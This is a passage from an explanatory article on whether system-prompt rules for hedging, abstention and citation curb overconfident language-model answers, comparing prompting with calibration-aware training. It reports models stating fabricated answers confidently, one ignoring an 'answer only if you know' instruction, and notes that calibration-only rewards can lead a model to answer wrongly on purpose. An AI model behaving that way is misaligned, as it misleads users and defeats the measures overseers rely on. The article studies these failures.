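# Whether hedging and citation rules in system prompts reduce unwarranted confidence

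## What the rules ask for and how their effect is measured

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before the user's first message. Many system prompts include rules that require the model to mark uncertain claims as uncertain, admit ignorance, or cite a source when the subject is law, medicine, money or safety. Developers write these rules because language models can state false things as confidently as true ones. Whether the rules fix this problem or only change how the answers look depends a good deal on what one measures.

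### Where the rules sit

*Prompt Governance?* (2026) distinguishes user prompts, which contain the immediate request, from system-level instructions, which rank higher and persist across interactions. In its example, a system-level instruction tells the model to avoid content about real public figures, and a user then asks for a homework essay about Taylor Swift. A model that gives the instruction priority refuses to write the essay.

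A model usually receives more than one layer of instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a chain of command in which the model's maker sets the foundations, the organisation that deploys the model adds its own prompt, and the user's style settings and personas come last. Users cannot inspect or change the layers above them. A law firm or pharmacy chain that builds an assistant on another company's model can therefore write its own rules of caution, within limits the maker has set.

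Anthropic publishes some of the instructions it gives its model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, its apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and the public text is the version for some of the chats with web search turned off. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains several hedging and citation rules. On legal and financial questions, Claude is to give people facts so they can decide for themselves, avoid confident recommendations, and mention that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor. When someone asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Claude is to find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it cannot find the label, it is to give no dose from memory and to refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

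### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included an admission of ignorance or a request for context.

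Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model learns spelling and grammar well because their patterns recur constantly, but it has no pattern from which to infer a birthday that appears in only one document.

Kalai and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem by comparing two tasks: writing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid and false ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because one can take the probability it assigns to a statement and call the statement valid when that probability exceeds a fixed cutoff. If the sorting goes badly, so must the writing:

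error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. For birthdays it is tiny, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The term δ is the difference between the model and its training text in the total probability of the statements above the cutoff, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. In a simplified setting, the theorem gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times.

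The result holds even when the training text contains no errors and many admissions of ignorance, but it applies only to the model at the end of this first stage. By the same reasoning, a model is more likely to be right about a filing deadline that thousands of web pages repeat than about the deadline for an unusual claim in a small jurisdiction. Readers can't tell from the prose which answer is more reliable, because the model has learned the grammar equally well in both cases.

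Later training should remove such errors, but the usual grading encourages guessing. Most benchmarks mark an answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, but if it abstains, it gets none. Such grading rewards guesses that OpenAI's own published rules discourage, since the rules rank admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters, whose preferences steer later training, often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, which teaches models to sound sure.

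Confidence is unwarranted when a model states a claim more firmly than its chance of being right justifies, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an accident victim who asks how long they have to file a complaint and is told, without qualification, that they have a year. That answer is reasonable from a friend who has just filed a case in the same court, but not from one who has only watched lawyer shows, even if a year is correct. Because a single answer reveals little about whether a model is overconfident, researchers have to look at many answers together.

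### Three rules applied to one question

Suppose a user writes, "I was hurt in a car accident. How long do I have to sue?" The law in the user's state allows two years, but the model, which has no rule telling it to be cautious, replies, "You have three years." A user who trusts that reply may lose the right to sue.

A **hedging rule** might read, "Mark any legal claim you are unsure of as uncertain." The reply becomes "You probably have three years, but deadlines vary, so check with a lawyer." The reply still contains the false number, so any benefit depends on the user checking it.

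An **abstention rule** might read, "If you don't know, say so instead of guessing." The reply becomes "I don't know the deadline in your state," which removes the false claim but leaves the user without a deadline. This wording doesn't specify how unsure the model must be before it abstains. Some versions add a confidence threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 75% likely to be right." Kalai and colleagues point out that such a threshold is equivalent to a scoring scheme. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention scores 0, then an answer with exactly a 75% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining.

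A **citation rule** might be "Give the statute for every legal deadline." The reply becomes "You have three years, under section 214 of the Civil Practice Code." The citation is fabricated if no such section exists, and unsupported if the section exists but covers contract disputes. The rule may work better with retrieval, in which a search supplies documents the model can use to answer. Given the right statute, the model may write "two years" and cite the statute correctly.

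A bad citation can be worse for the reader than none, because a section number looks like evidence. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto sort phrases that signal confidence into strengtheners ("I'm certain it's...") and weakeners ("I think it's..."), and find that mentions of a source can work as either. Even a claim that matches a real, relevant source can be false. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) gives the example of a model that copies the name of an office holder from an outdated passage, which makes its answer faithful to the passage but wrong about who holds the office today. An out-of-date copy of a statute would mislead in the same way. Huang also warns that a citation may support only part of the sentence it follows.

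### Fewer errors or fewer answers

If a developer adds one of these rules and then sees fewer bad answers, the change could have several causes. The model may be making fewer false claims, or it may be answering fewer questions. Its wording may have become more cautious while its claims stayed the same, as in the hedged reply about the deadline. Or its wording may now match its accuracy, so that it sounds sure where it is usually right and doubtful where it is often wrong. Only this last change removes unwarranted confidence from the answers the model still gives, and it can happen without reducing the number of errors.

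Two measures separate the first two effects. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. The false-answer rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Their product, as Huang sets out, is the share of all questions that end in a false answer, which can fall merely because the model answers fewer questions.

Results that OpenAI published for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how far the numbers can diverge. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. False answers per question asked fell by about two thirds, at a cost of only two points in right answers. Yet the newer model's false-answer rate was still 26 out of 48, or 54%, against 76% for o4-mini. A user who did receive an answer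 from the newer model was more likely than not to receive a wrong one. (The comparison is between two models, so it says nothing about the effect of a rule in the prompt.)

### Whether the model withholds the right answers

Neither measure shows whether an abstention rule withholds the answers that deserve it. For that a researcher needs to know what the model would have said. Zong and colleagues get at this with a two-stage test: the model first answers or abstains, and after each abstention the researchers make it give its best guess. They can then compute what is here called the targeting score:

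targeting score = (share of would-be errors withheld) − (share of would-be correct answers withheld)

A score of 1 means the model withheld every error and no correct answer. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it withheld correct answers more readily than errors. The score is an estimate because it uses the forced guess in place of the answer the model would have given without the rule, and the two may differ.

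A hypothetical model would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all, but an abstention rule leads it to skip some.

| What the model does | Answers given | Wrong answers given | False-answer rate | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0 |
| Withholds 40 at random (24 right, 16 wrong) | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0 |
| Withholds 30 wrong and 10 right | 60 | 10 | 16.7% | 0.58 |
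| Answers only 10, all of them right | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.17 |

Random abstention cuts the number of wrong answers from 40 to 24, which a careless evaluator could report as a 40% reduction in false claims. The remaining answers are no more reliable than before, because the model has withheld 40% of its errors (16 of 40) and 40% of its correct answers (24 of 60). The difference between the two rates is 0.

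In the third row, coverage is the same, but the model withholds 30 of 40 errors (75%) and 10 of 60 correct answers (16.7%), for a score of about 0.58. Of the 60 answers that reach the user, 10 are wrong.

In the last row, the model gives no false answers, but it also withholds 50 correct ones. How much that matters depends on the use. For a filing deadline, giving no answer may be much less harmful than giving a wrong one, but withholding that many correct answers would make a trivia game pointless.

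### Whether the wording matches the accuracy

Hedging rules do not change coverage, so their effect must be measured from the wording of the answers. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Words such as "probably" have no fixed value, so many researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

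The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and finds in each bin the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The error is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. An ECE of 0 is ideal. In an early test, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, a model from 2020, complete trivia answers that began "I'm 90% sure it's...", and only 57% of the completions were right. Across their tests of such percentages, the ECE ranged from 0.30 to 0.50, which is poor. Because the researchers supplied the phrase, the experiment shows that the stated confidence didn't match the accuracy, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 would have chosen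 those words.

ECE doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which is a serious limitation when evaluating hedging rules. If the model answers all of the 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, its ECE is 0.30. If a hedging rule then makes it attach "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer, the ECE drops to 0, a perfect score, even though all 40 errors remain and have the same stated confidence as the 60 correct answers.

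The Brier score, a second common measure, partly corrects for this. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The uniform 60% hedge scores 0.24. If the model instead gave 25% confidence to 40 answers, of which 10 were right, and 83% to the other 60, of which 50 were right, the ECE would again be about 0. But the Brier score would fall to 0.16, because the stated confidence would now help separate right answers from wrong ones.

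The uniform hedge has some value for the reader. Someone who had assumed that the model was right nine times in ten learns that it is right six times in ten. But any particular answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, with or without the hedge. If only the group of 40 were hedged, a hedged answer would be wrong 75% of the time and an unhedged one 16.7% of the time. A reader with time to check 40 answers would then check the hedged ones and catch 30 errors. If all 100 were hedged, the reader would have to pick 40 at random and would catch 16 errors on average.

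## The case for writing caution into the system prompt

Supporters of cautionary rules think that a model can often distinguish its unreliable answers from its reliable ones, but states both confidently because its training rewarded guessing. If they are right, a developer can remove much of the unwarranted confidence by asking for different behaviour in the system prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish sample rules that developers can copy.

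### OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, which came out in December 2025, contains a block of sample text against overconfident answers to questions that are ambiguous or need fresh information. It gives the model four instructions:

- Point out when a question is ambiguous, then either ask up to three precise questions or set out two or three plausible readings with labelled assumptions.
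- When facts such as prices or policies may have changed and there is no search tool, answer in general terms and mention that details may have changed.
- Never make up exact figures, line numbers or outside references when uncertain.
- When unsure, prefer wording such as "Based on the provided context…" to absolute claims.

If a user asks how long they have to sue after a car accident, the instruction on ambiguity should lead the model to ask where the accident happened, and the ban on made-up figures should stop it from giving a number it is unsure of. The advice on wording could backfire, because a model that writes "Based on the provided context, you have three years" when the conversation contains no statute makes a remembered number look as if it came from a document.

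OpenAI suggests a further block for legal, financial, compliance and safety-sensitive answers. (It doesn't name medicine, though many medical questions would presumably count as safety-sensitive.) Before finishing, the model should reread its answer and look for unstated assumptions, specific numbers or claims without a basis in the context, and overly strong words such as "always" and "guaranteed". "You have three years" fails this check because the number has no basis in the conversation and the answer assumes a state that the user never named. But the model must then soften or qualify what it finds and state its assumptions. It doesn't have to delete the number, so it can leave a wrong deadline in the answer and just add "probably".

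The guide ends with a long sample prompt for a research agent, a model that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The agent must browse and cite sources for every question that isn't purely creative, unless the user tells it not to browse. If it is unsure whether a search would help, it must search. OpenAI lists laws, prices and office-holders among the subjects that always require a search, along with any query containing a term the model is unsure of, and even general questions such as "what is an AI agent?" Citations go after each paragraph, or each group of closely related sentences, that contains non-obvious claims from the web. The agent must not invent citations, and if the user has ruled out browsing, it must not cite web sources. When it can't verify something, it must say so and explain what it did find.

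OpenAI attributes its recommendations to internal testing and customer feedback, but it publishes no measured effect for any of these rules. A developer can't tell from the guide how many of a model's false claims the self-check removes. OpenAI advises developers to change one thing at a time and rerun their own tests after each change.

### What OpenAI's later guides kept and dropped

The citation rules lasted longest and became stricter. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* requires the model to cite only sources it retrieved during the current task and to attach each citation to the claim it supports. The model must also label its inferences, report conflicts between sources, and narrow its answer or say it can't support a claim when the material is insufficient. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* includes the citation rules among the default additions for research work.

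OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a separate guide, explains the mechanics of citation. The developer's software gives each retrieved passage an identifier, the model cites that identifier, and the software extracts the citations and matches them to passages before the user sees the answer. The software can catch a fabricated identifier because it matches no passage. A citation to a real passage that doesn't support the text is harder to catch, so the developer still depends on the model obeying an instruction to cite only passages that directly support the text.

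OpenAI's advice on hedging changed more. For memos and other professional writing, including legal and policy work, OpenAI told developers to have GPT-5.4 prefer precise conclusions to generic hedging, and tie any real uncertainty to the exact missing fact or conflicting source. An answer about the filing deadline that might have ended with "details may have changed" under the older advice would now be closer to "I can't give the deadline without knowing which state the accident happened in", so the user knows what to supply. The GPT-5.4 guide also instructs the model to look up necessary information it lacks, or ask the user if it can't, rather than guess.

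OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to define which claims need support, how much evidence is enough, and what the model should do when evidence is missing. It reserves words such as "always" and "never" for true invariants, such as safety rules, and recommends conditional rules for decisions that require judgement, such as whether to search. In OpenAI's example, the model searches again if its answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim, but not to support wording it could safely make more generic.

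OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* omits the general block on uncertainty but still requires short answers to keep any material caveat. OpenAI also reports there that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, while cutting the amount of text processed by 41–66%. Those tests don't show whether a rule about factual caution is worth including, but they suggest that piling up rules can hurt performance.

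OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no section on uncertainty or citations. One of its sample prompts, for autonomous work, forbids unsolicited warnings and disclaimers about hypothetical risks. A developer who pasted that line into a legal assistant's prompt would be asking for fewer hedges. The closest thing to a hedging rule in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* is advice to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and continue the task.

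None of this shows that OpenAI found the older rules useless, and OpenAI doesn't give its reasons for the change. The GPT-6.2 prompts address behaviour that OpenAI has observed in the new models, so it may have seen less overconfidence to correct. The guides have also shifted towards agents that write code and finish long jobs, where a common complaint is that the model stops too soon to ask for confirmation. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has advised developers to start with the smallest prompt that passes their tests and add a block only when it fixes a measured failure. That advice would still justify an uncertainty rule for a developer whose own tests reveal confident errors.

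### Anthropic's advice and its own prompts

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* first recommends explicitly allowing Claude to say "I don't know". Anthropic asserts that this "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures. An older version of the advice, *Minimizing hallucinations*, called the technique "giving Claude an out". In the current version's example, Claude analyses a report on a possible takeover, and the prompt gives it a sentence to use if the report lacks the necessary information.

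For long documents, Anthropic recommends having Claude first extract exact quotations and then base its analysis only on those. Claude can also check a finished draft by looking for a quotation that supports each claim. If it finds none, it must replace the claim with empty brackets to show where something is missing. This check is stricter than the self-check for GPT-5.2, which lets an unsupported claim stay if it is softened. It also applies to fewer cases, because a model answering from memory has no document to quote.

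Anthropic has kept the main hedging rule in the prompts it writes for its own apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, and the November prompt for Claude Opus 5 contain the same instruction on legal and financial questions, word for word. In both, Anthropic also tells Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. For questions about message limits or a user's account, Anthropic has Claude say it doesn't know and refer the person to the support site.

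The published text of Claude's system prompt may not include every rule. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, asked Claude about a part of its instructions missing from Anthropic's page. Claude replied that its full prompt also contained blocks for particular features, including guidelines on web search and citations. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Anthropic may well have citation rules that outsiders can't examine.

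### How a rule could change an answer

Telling a model that it may admit ignorance could lead it to express doubt that its training taught it to suppress. But this permission alone does not specify how low the model's confidence should be before it does so.

A rule can supply one by stating the stakes. Suppose the prompt announces that a right answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has the higher expected score when

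pα − (1 − p)β > γ, or equivalently p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

The scheme Zong and colleagues use most gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scheme, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 1.4 / 2, or 70%. Without the reward for abstaining, the threshold would be 50%. Zong and colleagues expect announced penalties to influence a model's choice, as they influence people's, but don't claim that the model performs this calculation. A developer can also state the stakes in words. Anthropic introduces its ban on giving children's doses from memory by explaining that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler.

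The self-checks rely on the model rereading its answer. A model writes its answer piece by piece and may state a number before working through the assumptions behind it. When it rereads, it can compare the complete claim with the user's question and any documents. This should work best for errors that are visible in the text, such as a deadline that appears in none of the documents. If the wrong deadline comes from the model's memory, the model rereads the answer with the same faulty memory. The search for strong words has a different weakness, since a model can replace "guaranteed" with "likely" throughout an answer without finding out which claims are wrong.

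Finally, a rule can trigger a search. A search can replace a false deadline with the right one, while permission and stakes can at best keep the false one from the user. OpenAI's long list of subjects that always require browsing also makes the result depend much less on how well the model judges its own knowledge, because it has to look up a law even when it would otherwise have answered confidently. The benefit then depends on the search finding the right statute and the model reading it correctly.

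### Deciding whether to assert

Zong and colleagues offer a philosophical argument for rules that call for withholding answers. They extend their example of the accident victim by adding a friend who is a corporate lawyer and handles billion-dollar mergers. If this friend confidently names a filing deadline in a jurisdiction where they aren't authorised to practise, they may violate professional ethics rules and possibly the law. The friend's guess may be the best one available to the victim, but whether they should present it as an answer depends on what it is based on and what happens if it is wrong.

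Philosophers call the standards for when to assert something norms of assertion. In an influential account, Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. If this norm applies to language models, abstaining is part of a duty not to mislead people as well as a way to avoid errors.

Psychologists who study memory distinguish monitoring, in which people assess how well they know something, from control, in which they use that assessment to decide what to do. People can make their reports more accurate without remembering anything new by withholding the answers they feel least sure of, though they then report less. Zong and colleagues think a prompt can similarly make a model more accurate without adding to its knowledge. In their own prompt, they ask for a confidence score, state payoffs and add five general principles, including one against making assumptions without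 evidence. In most of their tests, the prompt improved the choice of which questions to leave unanswered.

The knowledge norm may be too strict for an assistant. A person who must file papers tomorrow may want a good guess, and a model that followed the norm without hedging would withhold many useful answers. Hedging partly solves this, because saying the deadline is "probably two years" requires knowing only that two years is the most likely figure. But the hedge must also be true, and "probably two years" is unwarranted if the answers a model marks "probably" are right only a third of the time.

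### Why deployers start with the prompt

A law firm that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic generally can't retrain it. The firm may also be unable to use some methods for filtering out weak answers, because they rely on the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, which OpenAI doesn't make available for GPT-6.2. But the firm fully controls the system prompt. Staff can add a sentence in the morning, test it on a few hundred past questions and remove it by evening if it makes the answers worse.

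The prompt also lets each deployer set its own trade-off between wrong answers and withheld ones, whereas the model's maker has to choose defaults that suit every use. The maker can't know that the firm practises in only two states, or which colleague should take the questions the assistant declines.

These advantages explain why a deployer would try the prompt first, but they don't show that a rule works, since an ineffective rule would have them too. Even an effective rule may need replacing when the model changes. OpenAI told developers moving to GPT-5.5 to start from a fresh baseline instead of carrying over every old instruction, because rules that helped earlier models could make the new one's answers mechanical.

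### What must be true for the rules to work

Rules tied to a subject are relatively easy for a model to follow. To obey "give no dose from memory", it must recognise that the question is about a child's medicine, but it doesn't have to assess whether the dose it would have given is correct. The drawback is that it also withholds doses it would have got right.

Rules that begin "if you are unsure" also require the model to have an internal signal of uncertainty that differs between the questions it will get right and those it will get wrong. The signal doesn't have to be well calibrated. A model that is 95% confident in all its correct answers and 85% confident in all its errors is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 90% would separate the two groups perfectly. If the model were 90% confident in everything, no threshold could separate them.

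The instruction must also make the model act on that signal. A model might give an answer 30% confidence when asked and still state it flatly, or it might respond to the rule by abstaining from almost everything. The targeting score will be near 0 in both cases, and also when the signal is missing, so a poor score doesn't show which condition has failed. Researchers can find out by asking the model for its confidence separately. If its stated confidence is clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it abstains equally often on both, the model has the signal and the instruction has failed to make the model act on it.

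## The case that the remedy lies in training and outside checks

Critics of hedging and citation rules doubt that a sentence in the system prompt can make a model act on its uncertainty after training has rewarded it for answering anyway. They would rather change the training, or let the model write without restrictions and have separate software check the result.

### Why guessing always pays

The main argument comes from Kalai and colleagues. Its first step is their theorem that early training leaves errors on facts the training text rarely repeats. The next step explains why later training fails to remove those errors, and it needs very little mathematics. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's best guess has probability p of being right:

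expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

A guess beats abstaining whenever it has a nonzero chance of being right. If the list of plausible answers is finite and includes the right one, at least one answer must have such a chance, so there is always a guess that beats abstaining.

If a model has no basis for choosing among filing deadlines of one, two, three, four or six years, and it guesses at random on 100 such questions, it will get about 20 right and 80 wrong. It will score 20% on the benchmark, which doesn't penalize the 80 false deadlines. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would score 0%.

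Kalai and colleagues also checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, that answer scores the same as a broken fix. The exception is WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user chats out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

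Developers use such scores when they choose data, algorithms and models to release, and these choices can make models more likely to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that the incentive to guess exists, but they don't measure how much overconfidence it causes. Developers can also resist it, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains far more often than o4-mini and is only slightly less accurate.

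### A prompt against a trained habit

A system prompt adds text for the model to read but does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether that text overcomes a habit of guessing depends on how well training has also taught the model to follow that kind of instruction.

The first version of the incentive argument, which OpenAI published in September 2025, opens with an example of a model guessing despite being told to answer only if it knew. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", "if you know". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. "If you know" is an abstention rule, though here it was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. A few trials from 2025 on one model can't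 show how often such rules fail.

OpenAI also reprints two charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the probabilities the model assigned to the options matched how often those options were right. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. Critics of prompting reason that if the wrong rewards can damage calibration, better rewards might repair it.

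### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward directly. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer, and it penalises both confident errors and needless doubt about right answers.

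If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, for example, the expected reward is −0.63 when the model claims 90% confidence and 0.01 when it claims 10%. Right-or-wrong grading would give an expected reward of 0.1 in both cases.

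Some other penalties would backfire. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If Damani and colleagues had used one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, labelled 50%, would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer the model knew to be wrong, labelled 0%, would earn 0, so the model could raise its reward by being wrong on purpose. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) does use a logarithmic rule to train models to state calibrated confidence on factual questions. Damani and colleagues warn that any method that rewards calibration alone invites deliberate errors, particularly from larger models.

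The researchers tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. They also tested each trained model with and without a prompt to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. This is one of the few direct comparisons of prompting and training. The last column averages results from six tests on which the models had not trained.

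| Training | Prompt to analyse uncertainty | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The prompt alone cut the calibration error on HotpotQA by 0.03, compared with 0.28 for the training alone. The prompt did somewhat better on the unfamiliar tests, but its reduction was still only about a third of the training's. Accuracy hardly changed.

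This is good evidence for training, with two reservations. The researchers asked the model for an analysis and a number, which is not quite the same as telling it to hedge. They also started from a model that had been through only the first stage of training and lacked the broad practice in following instructions that commercial assistants get, so a prompt may well have more effect on GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

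In the same experiment, the model's stated confidence after ordinary reinforcement learning was no better than chance at distinguishing right HotpotQA answers from wrong ones. But the model assigned a higher average probability to the words of a right answer than to those of a wrong one about 72% of the time. So the supporters of prompting have a point when they say that models have more information about their errors than they express, though asking this model for its confidence did not bring that information out.

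Puri, quoted in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026), says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The measurements support this only for unfamiliar tests, where calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. On HotpotQA itself, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model became much more accurate. After RLCR, the error on unfamiliar tests was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

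RLCR also does not teach a model to abstain. A guess with an accurate confidence score earns an average reward of at least 0, so the model keeps answering and gives its weak answers low scores. A person or a program must then decide what to do with a weak answer, such as a deadline given with 30% confidence.

### Matching hedges to the model's own consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence in numbers. They then had another model turn the numbers into words, because numbers are awkward in ordinary conversation.

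Their aim differs from ordinary calibration. They want a model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. During training, the model answers each question several times and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The researchers compare the scores with the agreement between the answers, and find the share of sentences where the two are close. They also ask the model to predict that share. The closeness of its prediction is

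Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Z is 1 when the model predicts the true share exactly, and 0.75 when it predicts 90% and the true share is 40%. When an attempt is better than average at matching confidence to consistency, training multiplies that part of its reward signal by 1 + Z. Good attempts therefore count for more when the model also judged them accurately, which is the "metacognitive feedback" of the title. The reward also has terms for accuracy and ordinary calibration.

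Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, scoring how well the model's expressed confidence matched its consistency, with 1 as a perfect match. For Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt designed to make the model reflect on its uncertainty raised the score from 0.60 to 0.67, while training and rewriting raised it to 0.82. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.54, 0.63 and 0.83. The prompt also lowered accuracy, from 31% to 28% for Llama and from 55% to 51% for Qwen. Training raised accuracy to 41% for Llama and 57% for Qwen.

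The prompt didn't work much better on larger models. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, below both of the small trained models. The two larger models were far more accurate, however, and a user who wants the right deadline would be better off with either of them.

A model's consistency is also a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. If a model answers "three years" nineteen times out of twenty but the correct legal answer is two, a hedge that reflects its consistency would be "almost certainly three years". Liu and colleagues themselves warn that better self-assessment doesn't replace verification.

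### Training a model to follow a stated target

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to answer only when their confidence meets a target set in the prompt, such as 90%, and otherwise to abstain. In training, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses more points as the target rises, with a penalty of 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

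Other researchers had already tried this reward, and their model ignored the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to a common training algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets four right:

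- **Target of 50%:** The rewards are 1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so right answers end up at +1 and wrong ones at −1.
- **Target of 90%:** The rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so right answers again end up at +1 and wrong ones at −1.

The division cancels the larger penalty, so the model has little reason to treat the two targets differently. He and colleagues removed the division, which leaves ±1 at the lower target and ±5 at the higher one. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so questions with high targets began to dominate the training. They solved this by gradually shrinking all the rewards at high targets during training.

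With these changes, a single model learned to respond to the target. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to about 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, higher targets removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, so the model was abstaining selectively.

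The method did badly on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts. When forced to answer, the 4B model got about 5% right, so it should have abstained from nearly every question for most accuracy targets. Instead, its answers fell short of the targets by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary training. It abstained more often, but still scored below a model that always abstains. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, did little better.

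He et al. suggest that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, it has less chance of separating the questions it can answer from those it can't. This seriously weakens the case for training, because Kalai et al.'s theorem predicts errors on rare facts. A question about an unusual filing deadline, for example, is much more like a SimpleQA question than a mathematics problem.

### Treating the output as a draft

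Outside checks could help most with such facts because they don't depend on the model's memory. Checking software splits the model's draft into separate claims, looks for evidence on each one, and then keeps, corrects or deletes it. If the draft lists a three-year deadline to sue and the statute sets two years, the software can find the error however confident the draft sounds.

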